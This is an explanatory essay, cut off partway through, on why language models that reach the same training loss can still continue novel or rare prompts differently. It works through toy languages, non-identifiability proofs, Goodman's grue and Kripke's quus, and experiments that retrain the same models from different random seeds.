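# How language models that fit the same training text can differ on new prompts

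## What is a language model trained to do, and when is a prompt new to it?

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, called the corpus, by repeatedly adjusting it to put more probability on the text that came next. Well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out this way.

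Training scores a language model only on existing text. But the trained model will continue any prompt, including one unlike anything in the corpus, and two models with the same score can continue that prompt quite differently. This matters to anyone who wants to ask a model about a situation nobody has described.

### Tokens and log loss

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single characters and merges neighbours into longer chunks by a fixed list of rules. The resulting tokens can look odd. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, keeps "thanks" whole but splits "Thinging" into "T", "hing" and "ing".

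A model predicts one token at a time. Its probability for a whole text is the product of its predictions at each step:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 1/4 as the first word of a document, then gives "cat" 1/32, then "sat" 1/8. The probability it gives to a document starting with "The cat sat" is 1/4 × 1/32 × 1/8, or 1/1024.

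Log loss, the training penalty, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Many papers call it cross-entropy loss. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, and the losses on the three words above are 2, 5 and 3 bits, 10 in total. If the model had given "sat" a probability of 1/2, its loss on that word would have been 1 bit instead of 3. The loss on a token ranges from zero, when the model gave the right token probability 1, to infinity, when it gave the right token probability 0.

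At the third step, the model gave 7/8 of its probability to words other than "sat". The loss on this text is the same whether that 7/8 went to "slept" or to "carburettor". Training on other documents will correct a model that gives "carburettor" a high probability after "cat", but only for openings that appear in those documents.

Averaged over all the text a source might produce, the loss splits into two parts:

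$$H(p, q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of the text and $q$ is the model. The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model's expected loss can be lower. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss due to the model's errors. It is zero when the model's probability for every text matches the true one.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so developers estimate it with the test loss, which is the loss on documents held back from training. A model that had only memorised its corpus would have a high test loss. Large models have a low one, so they generalise in the statistical sense, meaning that what they learned carries over to further text from the same source. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that this success leaves much of what people care about in language models unexplained,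 because it concerns only text from the same source.

### Three ways for a prompt to be new

The source of a corpus can be described as a training distribution, which gives each possible text the probability that it would appear in a corpus collected the same way. The corpus is a finite sample from this distribution. The distribution's support is the set of texts that have a probability above zero.

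The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives the example of a toy language whose only texts are runs of the letter *a*. A run of length *n* has probability $2^{-(n+1)}$, so the empty text has probability 1/2, "a" has 1/4, "aa" has 1/8, and so on. The support contains every run of *a*s, however long, but not "ab". Nobody can write down the distribution for English or any other natural language.

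With that in hand, a prompt can be new in three different senses.

**The prompt cannot occur in the training data.** In the toy language, this is true of any prompt with a *b* in it. In real models, the tokenizer rules out some sequences. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "the" as one token, as well as "t" and "he", which together spell the same word. The tokenizer always encodes the word as the single token, so the pair "t", "he" never stands for "the" in the training data, however large the corpus. Vieira and colleagues point out that models still give such sequences some probability, because the last step of the computation, a function called softmax, turns scores into probabilities and never outputs an exact zero. The model's support therefore includes sequences outside the support of the training distribution.

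**The prompt could occur, but is extremely rare.** Outside such technical cases, it is hard to rule any text out, because people type all sorts of things. Reizinger and colleagues treat tiny but positive probabilities as more realistic than zero, and for ordinary prose that seems right. In practice the difference may not matter much, since what a model does with a text that almost never comes up has little effect on the loss.

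**A prompt can be new simply because it is absent from the training sample.** This is normal for text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) searched for 2,000 everyday English sentences, written by volunteers for a public collection, in the corpus of OLMo 3, an open model. Only 826 of them appeared in full in that corpus, which has about 6 trillion tokens, and 358 did in a smaller corpus of openly licensed text with some 460 billion tokens.

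Longer passages are even more likely to be new. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the Pile, a corpus of 334 billion tokens, for strings from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after it was collected. They found that 5% of the two-token strings, 98% of the ten-token strings, and all of the hundred-token strings were missing from the Pile. Models produce new strings at nearly the same rate. For example, 93% of the ten-token strings generated by Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile, were not in it.

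The term *novel prompt* is best kept for prompts whose probability under the training distribution is zero, or so small that no training text resembles them, though there is no agreed measure of resemblance. These are the prompts that cause trouble. Calling a prompt novel whenever it isn't in the corpus word for word would be too broad, because nearly every prompt longer than a few words would qualify. That is also the only kind of novelty that test loss measures, because held-out documents consist almost entirely of strings the model has never processed. A model with a low test loss handles those strings well.

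A prompt's absence from the training text is harmless in itself, except when the prompt contains a token that rarely or never appears in that text. A model's vocabulary can include such tokens because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller dataset. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes how a prompt containing one can set off garbled output. The model can apply what it learned about familiar tokens to a new arrangement of them, but it has learned almost nothing about a token it has never processed.

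### Hypotheses, inductive bias and prompts

A hypothesis here is a complete rule for continuing every possible prompt. Any trained model implements one, because it outputs next-token probabilities after any string of tokens, including strings its developers never considered.

In the toy language, one hypothesis is that whatever came before, the text adds another *a* or stops, with probability 1/2 each. Another is the same, except that after any *b*, the text adds ten more *b*s and then stops. The two hypotheses disagree about what follows "ab", but they agree on every text in the support. They therefore have the same loss, even though a human reader will find the first more sensible. Inductive bias is whatever makes training arrive at one well-fitting hypothesis instead of another. It includes the network's architecture, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights) and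 the initialization (the weights' starting values).

Prompting a model amounts to conditioning it. The probability of a continuation, given a prompt, is a fraction:

$$p(\text{continuation} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{p(\text{prompt followed by continuation})}{p(\text{prompt})}$$

If one document in a million opens with a certain sentence, and one in four million opens with that sentence followed by "However", then the probability of "However" after that sentence is the second frequency divided by the first, or 1/4. For a prompt outside the support, meaning one with probability zero, this fraction is zero over zero, so there is no correct answer for a model to match. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) therefore defines the conditional distribution only for prompts with positive probability. A real model still produces a next token for any prompt, because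 it computes the token from its weights and not by this division.

The condition is also about text. It is an observation conditional, meaning that it has the form "this text was observed" rather than "this event happened". A model can therefore predict documents very well and still be a poor guide to the things they describe. In an example from Wagner and Abend, models lean towards "heads" even after a prompt that calls the coin fair, because people mostly write "heads". They also cite a finding that models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

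### Base models and assistants

Everything so far describes a base model, which developers train only to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and then usually reward it for responses that people prefer. Wagner and Abend note that the reward alone is highest when the model puts all its probability on the single best response. In practice, a penalty for moving too far from the base model limits this effect. Even with this penalty, the aim of training has changed, so an assistant's output probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how a document would continue.

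According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) in *The Persona Selection Model*, predicting text teaches a model to simulate all the kinds of people and figures who appear in it, and the later training brings out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. A base model does not default to any one character or to taking turns in a conversation, so researchers prompt it by writing the beginning of a document for it to continue. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), for example, prompts base models with "My job is to" to get a description of a speaker.

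*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) tested open models on a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and then request either a harmless task or a harmful one, depending on the result. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. Nguyen swapped heads and tails between the tasks to cancel out any general preference for "heads". Base models of every size gave the harmless side a probability close to 50%, with one mild exception. Most of the assistants gave it a higher probability. The figure was about 83% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 assistant, but only about 54% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant. Since the models were predicting the user's words, the training that turned base models into assistants had changed more than their predictions of the assistant's own lines.

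Models differ more on token sequences that their tokenizer would never produce. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave models ordinary questions in random tokenizations that never occur in training. Across 20 benchmarks, a Qwen 2.5 assistant kept 93.4% of its usual performance and an OLMo 2 assistant kept 73.1%. When the prompts were split into single characters, base models gave garbled answers that began like "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues plausibly suggest that both kinds of model process the strange tokens as if they were misspellings. A base model would then continue in the same style, as a good predictor of badly spelled documents should, while an assistant has learned to keep its response separate from the style of the question. Findings about how assistants handle new prompts are therefore weak evidence about base models, and vice versa.

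### A report from 2061

Some researchers have trained base models only on old text, so that more recent events are new to them. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one on English text from 1700 to 1913 and measured its loss on short, dated descriptions of 2,344 historical events up to 2025. The loss averaged 1.235 bits per byte (roughly, per letter) for events before the cutoff and 1.604 for events after it. Over a hundred letters, the difference is 37 bits, which makes the later description about a hundred billion times less probable. The date counts towards the loss, so some of the rise may come from the year alone. But a modern model's loss stayed roughly flat over the same decades, so the rise is not just because the later descriptions are harder to predict.

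In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) found a similar rise with a larger model trained on pre-1931 text, steepest for events of the 1950s and 1960s. Neither team fully excluded text written after its cutoff date. The 1913 model could date the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, probably because its training data included a late volume of a series that began in 1882, and the 1930 model had learned details of the Second World War.

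Present-day models are in the same position with respect to a prompt like this one:

> LISBON, 14 March 2061. Parliament voted on Monday to dissolve the Portuguese state and transfer its duties to the national pension fund. Asked who would now command the army, the fund's director said

A corpus from 2026 could contain this text as satire or as the start of a short story, but not as a genuine news report from 2061. Under one hypothesis that fits the existing text, the date is an ordinary dateline and the continuation should read like a wire service report. Under another, any date later than the corpus is a sign of fiction, and the director should speak like a character in a novel. Both hypotheses could have the same loss on all text written so far, in which case developers could not tell from the loss which one a trained model follows.

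## Why does the training loss not settle what a model says on a new prompt?

The training loss weights each prompt by how often it occurs in the training text, so a prompt that never occurs does not count. A model could therefore continue the 2061 report from Lisbon as news or as fiction without changing its loss.

### The loss, one prompt at a time

A model's excess loss, the part due to its own errors, is the KL divergence between the true distribution $p$ and the model $q$. It is an average over whole texts:

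$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{x} p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Both $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are products of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per token. Each term depends on the token and on the text before it, called the prefix. Collecting all the terms with the same prefix $h$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{h} p(h)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

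where $p(h)$ is the probability that a text begins with $h$. The divergence on the right compares the true and predicted distributions for whatever comes next, including the end of the text.

In the toy language whose texts are runs of *a*s, one text in four begins with "aa", and after that the text continues with another *a* or stops, with probability 1/2 each. A model that gives another *a* a probability of 3/4 has a divergence of 0.21 bits at this prefix. This adds about 0.05 bits to its loss, because only a quarter of texts begin with "aa". The same mistake after ten *a*s adds only 0.0002 bits, because one text in 1,024 gets that far. No mistake after "ab" adds to the loss, because no text begins that way.

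*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) points out that the best possible prediction at any single prefix is the true distribution. The formula therefore implies that a model with zero excess loss must predict that distribution exactly after every prefix that can occur.

### The prompt "abaa"

Reizinger and colleagues study a slightly richer language, in which every text is a number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, such as "ab", "aabb" or "aaabbb". Two rules define the language: a text has as many *a*s as *b*s (the counting rule), and no *a* comes after a *b* (the ordering rule).

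Nothing a model adds to the prompt "abaa" can make it follow the ordering rule, but the model can still satisfy the counting rule, for example by adding "bb" and stopping, which gives three of each letter. Reizinger and colleagues describe two models that both complete "aa" with "bb" but differ on "abaa". One adds "abbb", for four of each letter, and the other adds "bbaa", for five *a*s and three *b*s. Both models can have the lowest possible loss, because "abaa" has probability zero in the training distribution.

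Most prompts are like this in such a language. Of the 256 eight-letter strings of *a*s and *b*s, only five can begin a text: eight *a*s, seven *a*s and a *b*, and so on down to four of each. The loss does not constrain what a model does after the other 251.

More data would not help, since even an infinite corpus would contain none of those 251 openings. A property is called non-identifiable if the loss cannot determine it even with unlimited data, and whether a model follows the counting rule after "abaa" is one example. Reizinger and colleagues use the term *functional non-identifiability* for this case, in which the probabilities of all the texts in a language do not determine how a model continues some prompts. The networks they trained did follow the counting rule some of the time, so something other than the loss must explain why.

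### Prompts that are merely rare

Few prompts in real text have a probability of exactly zero. If every string had some positive probability, only one set of predictions would reach the minimum loss, but a model's predictions on a rare prompt can still have almost no effect on the loss.

Suppose a prefix has a probability of $10^{-12}$. One model predicts correctly after it, and another diverges from the truth there by 10 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. An error of 10 nats is what a model incurs by giving the right token a probability 22,000 times too small.) If the models agree everywhere else, their expected losses differ by

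$$10^{-12} \times 10 = 10^{-11} \text{ nats.}$$

For comparison, when Reizinger and colleagues trained the same small network repeatedly with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), the loss on held-out text typically varied by about 0.001, which is a hundred million times as much.

A corpus of $10^{10}$ documents would contain this prefix 0.01 times on average. There is therefore about a 99% chance that the prefix would not appear and the two models would have exactly the same training loss. Their losses would be even less likely to differ on a smaller held-out set.

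The training loss can constrain a model's answer even when the exact prompt is improbable. At 3 bits a token, a particular passage of a hundred tokens has a probability of about $10^{-90}$, but such passages together make up almost all text of that length. A model that wrote nonsense after every one of them would therefore have a very high loss.

The effect on the training loss depends on the combined probability of all the prompts on which two models differ. The $10^{-12}$ is therefore best read as the probability of a whole group of prompts, such as news reports that describe the dissolution of a European state by its pension fund. Two models can differ on such a group with almost no effect on the loss, but the effect would be larger if they differed on news reports in general.

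### A model that fails to learn from examples

Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind about in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American, Dante was", a model with this ability continues with "Italian".

Reizinger and colleagues start from a proof by Xie and colleagues about a simplified kind of corpus, in which each document has a hidden topic and a random process that depends on the topic generates the words. Under certain assumptions, a perfect predictor of such a corpus learns in context, meaning that after enough examples in the prompt, its most probable answer is the right one. Reizinger and colleagues then construct a second predictor whose predictions are almost identical to the first's but whose most probable answer is wrong.

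1. Choose a number of examples, *n*, large enough for the perfect predictor to succeed.
2. Copy all of its predictions except the final answer after *n* examples.
3. For that answer, move just enough probability from the best candidate to the second best to reverse their order. If they had 0.60 and 0.30, they might now have 0.44 and 0.46.

With those numbers, the divergence at the changed prompts is about 0.06 nats. The excess loss is this divergence multiplied by the probability that a document consists of *n* examples and a question. Such a document needs a separator, such as a line break, at regular intervals. If each separator has at most a 1/10 chance of appearing in the right place, ten examples have a probability of at most $10^{-10}$, and the excess loss is below $10^{-11}$ nats. Adding more examples can make the excess loss arbitrarily small.

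Reizinger and colleagues call a property *ε-non-identifiable* when some model without it is within a divergence of ε from a model that has it. In-context learning is ε-non-identifiable for every ε above zero.

The rival model in the proof fails fairly mildly. It still gives the right answer a probability of 0.44, and if it is altered on prompts with ten examples, it still learns from nine. The argument would also work with a more severe failure. Giving the right answer almost no probability would raise the loss at each altered prompt to perhaps 10 nats, which is still negligible after multiplying by $10^{-10}$. Altering the model on every longer prompt as well would add little, since longer prompts are even rarer.

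A model that also failed on short prompts would have a higher training loss, though, because ordinary text is full of lists and tables in which two or three entries show how the next one should look. Low loss can therefore still explain why language models learn in context at all, but the proof shows that it cannot guarantee this ability on prompts much longer or stranger than the ones in the corpus.

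### At the lowest possible loss

This freedom can remain even when the loss is close to its minimum. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied models with such low losses. They introduced the term *saturation regime* for models whose predictions match the true probabilities, so that the loss equals the entropy of the text. To find the entropy, they generated text from sources with known probabilities, such as random grammars. Their models predicted a missing word instead of the next one, but the loss has the same form.

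Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so it is unclear whether today's language models are in this regime. Reizinger and colleagues describe large models as often having near-optimal loss, while Liu and colleagues thought in 2022 that the saturation regime was still too expensive to reach on real large-scale data. The question here doesn't depend on who is right, because a prompt with probability zero has no weight at any level of loss. A model far from the minimum has at least as much freedom in how it responds to such a prompt as a model at the minimum.

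On text like its training data, a model with low next-token loss also produces longer passages that are hard to tell from real ones. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows this using distinguishers, which are procedures for telling a model's text from real text. If a distinguisher works on a model's continuations, the model's next-token loss can still be reduced. But the result concerns documents from the training distribution, and "abaa" has no real continuation to compare with.

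Two networks in the saturation regime can also make identical predictions with different weights, which Reizinger and colleagues call *parameter non-identifiability*. For example, a large network can reproduce a small one exactly if its extra weights are set to zero. The two networks then continue every prompt in the same way, but they can respond differently to further training, such as the training that produces an assistant. Liu and colleagues found that larger networks did better than smaller ones when adapted to new tasks, even at almost the same loss.

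Models can also differ in their internal representation of a prompt, which is the list of numbers a network computes before turning them into probabilities. *All or None* (2024) gives an example of two models that have the same next-token distribution but whose representations are not linear transformations of each other. This is possible because the vectors for the possible tokens leave one direction of the representation unused. When the vectors use every direction, models that agree exactly on all inputs must have linearly related representations.

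Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the average divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when their representations are far from linearly related. Such models agree on nearly all the data for different internal reasons, so we should not readily assume that they will agree on new prompts.

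### Every string gets some probability

A real model gives every string a positive probability, so it has a definite answer even to "abaa". Does that settle the matter?

The quality of a model's output depends on where its probabilities came from. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that a model that cannot tell exactly which words are impossible has to give each of them a little probability, because the loss on a single word has no upper limit. They treat a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a small share of a nearly uniform one. In this idealised picture, the probability a model gives to an impossible word protects it against a very large loss and carries almost no information about language.

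They show what can happen using a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text. They mixed in a small uniform probability for every word, so this model, too, has a well-defined answer to every prompt, and then generated text from it. One sample began as a plausible medical description and then turned into "uncle cowork Carssoild Gareth focused". After a single stray word, the last four words matched nothing in the training text, so the model had no counts to use and drew its next word almost at random, which produced another unfamiliar prefix.

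Another version of the objection is that if people might write anything at all, every prompt has a true distribution of continuations. But the loss rewards a model for matching that distribution only in proportion to the probability of the prompts concerned, so the reward is again $10^{-11}$ nats.

### Shared weights

A better objection is that a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, whereas a table of counts stores the answer to each one separately. This is why networks seldom fail the way the 5-gram model does. For example, Hewitt and colleagues note that a network can predict "home" in a context where its training text had only "house". Training on common prompts therefore changes the answers to rare ones, and a network cannot easily learn an unusual response to "abaa" without also changing its response to "aabb".

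A model's predictions on different prompts are tied together, which is the main reason to expect anything sensible from it on a new prompt. But this tie does not come from the loss. The training loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to the training text, so a network and an enormous table of counts that make the same predictions on that text have the same loss, whatever they predict on other text.

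Fitting a curve to points works the same way. A straight line through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) reaches a height of 10 at $x = 10$. The cubic curve

$$y = x + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

passes through the same three points and reaches 514. Anyone who allows only straight lines gets a single answer, but the restriction to straight lines did that work, and the error on the three points is zero for both curves.

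A network's inductive bias is a restriction of this sort, though a much looser one. Architectures differ in how they link a model's outputs on different prompts, which is why *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) compares several of them on prompts that break a rule. Networks with the same architecture can still differ on new prompts. Reizinger and colleagues steered networks of one architecture towards the counting rule or away from it by adding training examples of how to continue rule-breaking prompts, with little change in the loss on ordinary text.

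They also suggest that a property the loss leaves open might become identifiable if we consider only the models that training can reach. If inductive bias were strong enough, every training run might produce a model that gives the same answer to "abaa". We would have to study training to establish this, because measuring the loss could not show it.

### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the underlying problem, which is older than language models, with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But they predict different colours for an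 emerald first examined after that date.

Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject the word, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a person starts with. His example adds a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman thought people should prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have relied on it in many past predictions and on "grue" in hardly any. Entrenchment is a fact about the people making the predictions and adds nothing to the evidence about emeralds. It has the same role as inductive bias in a network.

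The two readings of the Lisbon report differ in the same way. They agree about every dateline up to the end of the corpus and disagree about later ones. The language-model case is harder, though. Nobody seriously expects blue emeralds, but texts dated 2061 are fiction at present, so a careful reader could defend either continuation.

Saul Kripke gave an arithmetic example in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. All the person's past sums fit "plus", but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. A sceptic asks what makes it true that the person meant plus all along.

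Kripke argues that the sceptic is not answered by saying that plus is the simpler hypothesis. He also objects to the answer that the person meant plus because they were disposed to say "125". Nobody has dispositions about numbers too large to handle, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Also, a disposition determines what someone will say, whereas the meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine what they ought to say.

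A language model's weights determine its output for 68 + 57, and anyone can see that output by running the prompt. Whether the output is correct is a separate question, as it is for the person's answer. For a prompt outside the support of the training distribution, neither the weights nor the corpus provides a standard of correctness. To call one continuation of "abaa" better than another, we have to choose a standard, such as the counting rule, and justify it.

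## Do models with the same loss really behave differently on unfamiliar text?

They do, but how much they differ varies greatly from test to test. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train the same model many times, changing only the seed, and check that all the copies do equally well on held-out data. They then test the copies on something unlike the training data.

### Fifty copies of an image classifier

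In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues ran this experiment on models for images, medical records and language. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

Underspecification is easy to confuse with a more familiar problem, misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had made around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training photographs, so the most accurate model would use them, and every copy should have the same fault. Under underspecification, a good model and a bad one fit the training data equally well, so copies should differ from one another. The sign of underspecification is therefore a wide spread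 in the copies' scores, not just a low average.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. On held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on clean photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

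The spread depended on the kind of damage. When the photographs were too bright instead of pixelated, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A larger network trained on much more data varied less on pixelated images (0.8 points) but still varied by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

These differences could be luck, since some copies will score higher by chance on any finite test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The copies that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average copy by only 0.02 percentage points on the other half. So on images like the training data, the copies were almost equally good, and the higher scores were due to chance. But when the test images came from a different distribution, Jordan found differences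 between copies that were not due to chance, which supports D'Amour and colleagues' interpretation of their results.

### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known language example is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy, Min and Linzen took 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model that predicts missing words, and fine-tuned (further trained) each one to decide whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, and their training differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added layer that outputs the answer.

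On held-out sentence pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then used pairs designed to catch copies that take a shortcut and assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

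Random guessing would score 50%, so even the best copy had not mastered the distinction. The copies ranged from always using the shortcut to using it some of the time. They differed mainly on this kind of sentence pair, and their results were reasonably consistent in the test's other five main categories.

Earlier experiments had found that the seed could determine which of two rules (grammatical rules, for example) a small network learned, but they used artificial training data designed to fit both rules. McCoy and colleagues used ordinary English sentences that were not designed for this purpose.

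The copies seem to have settled into two different solutions. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that handled the word-overlap traps relatively well lie in a different basin of the loss from the copies that failed badly. A basin is a region of weight settings where the loss is low, surrounded by higher loss. Loss on the training task is about equally low in both basins.

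These copies shared one pretrained model, so the result is weak evidence about how base models differ. D'Amour and colleagues provided some of the missing evidence by pretraining a larger BERT five times and fine-tuning each version 20 times. Accuracy on the standard test again stayed within about a point, but accuracy on the trap sentences depended on both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed.

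They also tested the five pretrained models without fine-tuning, on a benchmark called StereoSet. Each model scored three ways of filling a gap in a text: one that matched a social stereotype, one that went against it and one that made no sense. The overall scores differed by up to 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data. The five models differed less in how well they rejected nonsense, which resembles their training task, than in how much they preferred stereotypes. Five models is a small sample, but this is among the most direct of the older evidence.

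### When accuracy carries over

A model's performance on new data is often predictable from its performance on familiar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, on the kind of data they were trained for and on data from other distributions. The models used both old and new methods, and they differed in how long they were trained and on how much data. For many pairs of datasets, when one accuracy was plotted against the other, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line, once the percentages were rescaled to stretch the ends near 0% and 100%.

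Miller and colleagues tested models trained to classify small photographs into ten categories. They used a second set of photographs that other researchers had collected in a similar way to the first. A straight line relating accuracy on the first set to accuracy on the second accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models.

Some of the other data came from WILDS, a benchmark of changes in data that occur in real use. One task was to classify satellite images taken in later years than the training images, and each model's score came from the region of the world where it performed worst. On this task, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation.

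Results were very different on another WILDS task, in which models had to detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital absent from the training data, where staining and imaging differed. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged the accuracy of each type of model over ten training runs, so the seed cannot be the only cause.

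These results can be reconciled with D'Amour and colleagues'. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, and a much better classifier is, unsurprisingly, usually better on other photographs too. D'Amour and colleagues compared models of nearly identical quality, for which a line predicts nearly identical accuracy on new data. The differences between such models are mostly scatter around the line, which can be tiny for one change in the data and large for another.

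Models with similar accuracy can also disagree on many individual inputs. D'Amour and colleagues tested their 50 ResNets on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions. The ResNets had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. But two ResNets gave different answers on 50.9% of the photographs, compared with 24.5% for ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of objects. Disagreement tends to rise on unfamiliar inputs, so some researchers use it as a warning signal.

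For prompting, agreement between models is probably a more useful measure than accuracy. A news report from 2061 has no correct continuation, so nobody can score a model's accuracy on it, but we can still check whether two equally good models would continue it in the same way.

### Base models from different seeds

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, made this kind of comparison possible for base models. They extended Pythia, a family of open language models, to ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The runs used the same 300-billion-token corpus but different initial weights and a different order of documents.

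Training was mostly stable across the 50 runs. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and their internal representations of grammar and meaning developed in similar ways. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size. Their loss jumped suddenly during training and they ended up with worse scores, so they are examples of training going wrong rather than of models with equal loss behaving differently.

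Even so, the stable runs often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa reached about 0.5 around step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If a question has four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models pick the same one about 62% of the time. The questions were ordinary ones, on subjects such as science, and these weak models get many of them wrong. Stronger models would have to agree more, if only because more of their answers would be right.

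Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models' full probability distributions over the next token. For five of the ten runs at each size, they computed the KL divergence between pairs of models, averaged over 4,662 positions in held-out text. This measure reflects any difference between two models' probabilities, including differences that do not change the most likely token.

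They found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all the models give every token roughly the same probability, so they agree, though they have learned nothing.
2. By step 256, they have learned how common each token is but hardly use the context. They agree even more closely.
3. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they start using the context, each in a somewhat different way, and move sharply apart.
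4. After that, the larger models slowly come back together. The smallest mostly do not, and end up about as far apart as they began.

The loss fell in every phase, including the third. Two models that start close together and far from the true distribution can both get closer to it while moving away from each other.

If agreement keeps improving with size, models much bigger than 410 million parameters, including today's leading models, should agree closely on ordinary text. But these results are averages, and agreement varied widely between tokens. Models agreed best on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. In a sample of tokens, the divergence was 0.01 where the next token was the fragment "ptions", about 0.41 for a mid-range token and 2.87 for "LEY".

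Rare tokens are usually harder to predict, but difficulty alone does not seem to explain why models agree less on them. Fehlauer and colleagues grouped tokens by the trained model's loss and found similar levels of agreement for losses anywhere from 1 bit to more than 8 bits. Agreement depended more on how frequent the tokens were. This is roughly what one would expect if models agree most where the training data contains many examples.

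Still, a prompt can be familiar even when its next token is rare. Every passage came from the same source as the training data, so the study doesn't directly measure how the models behave on novel prompts. Fehlauer and colleagues also tested pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and saw broadly the same phases in how strongly the models preferred the grammatical one.

### Different optimizers and architectures

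In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that switching the optimizer or architecture, a bigger change than using a new seed, made surprisingly little difference. They trained base models with 124 million parameters on web text using six optimizers, and compared their losses on each piece of held-out text.

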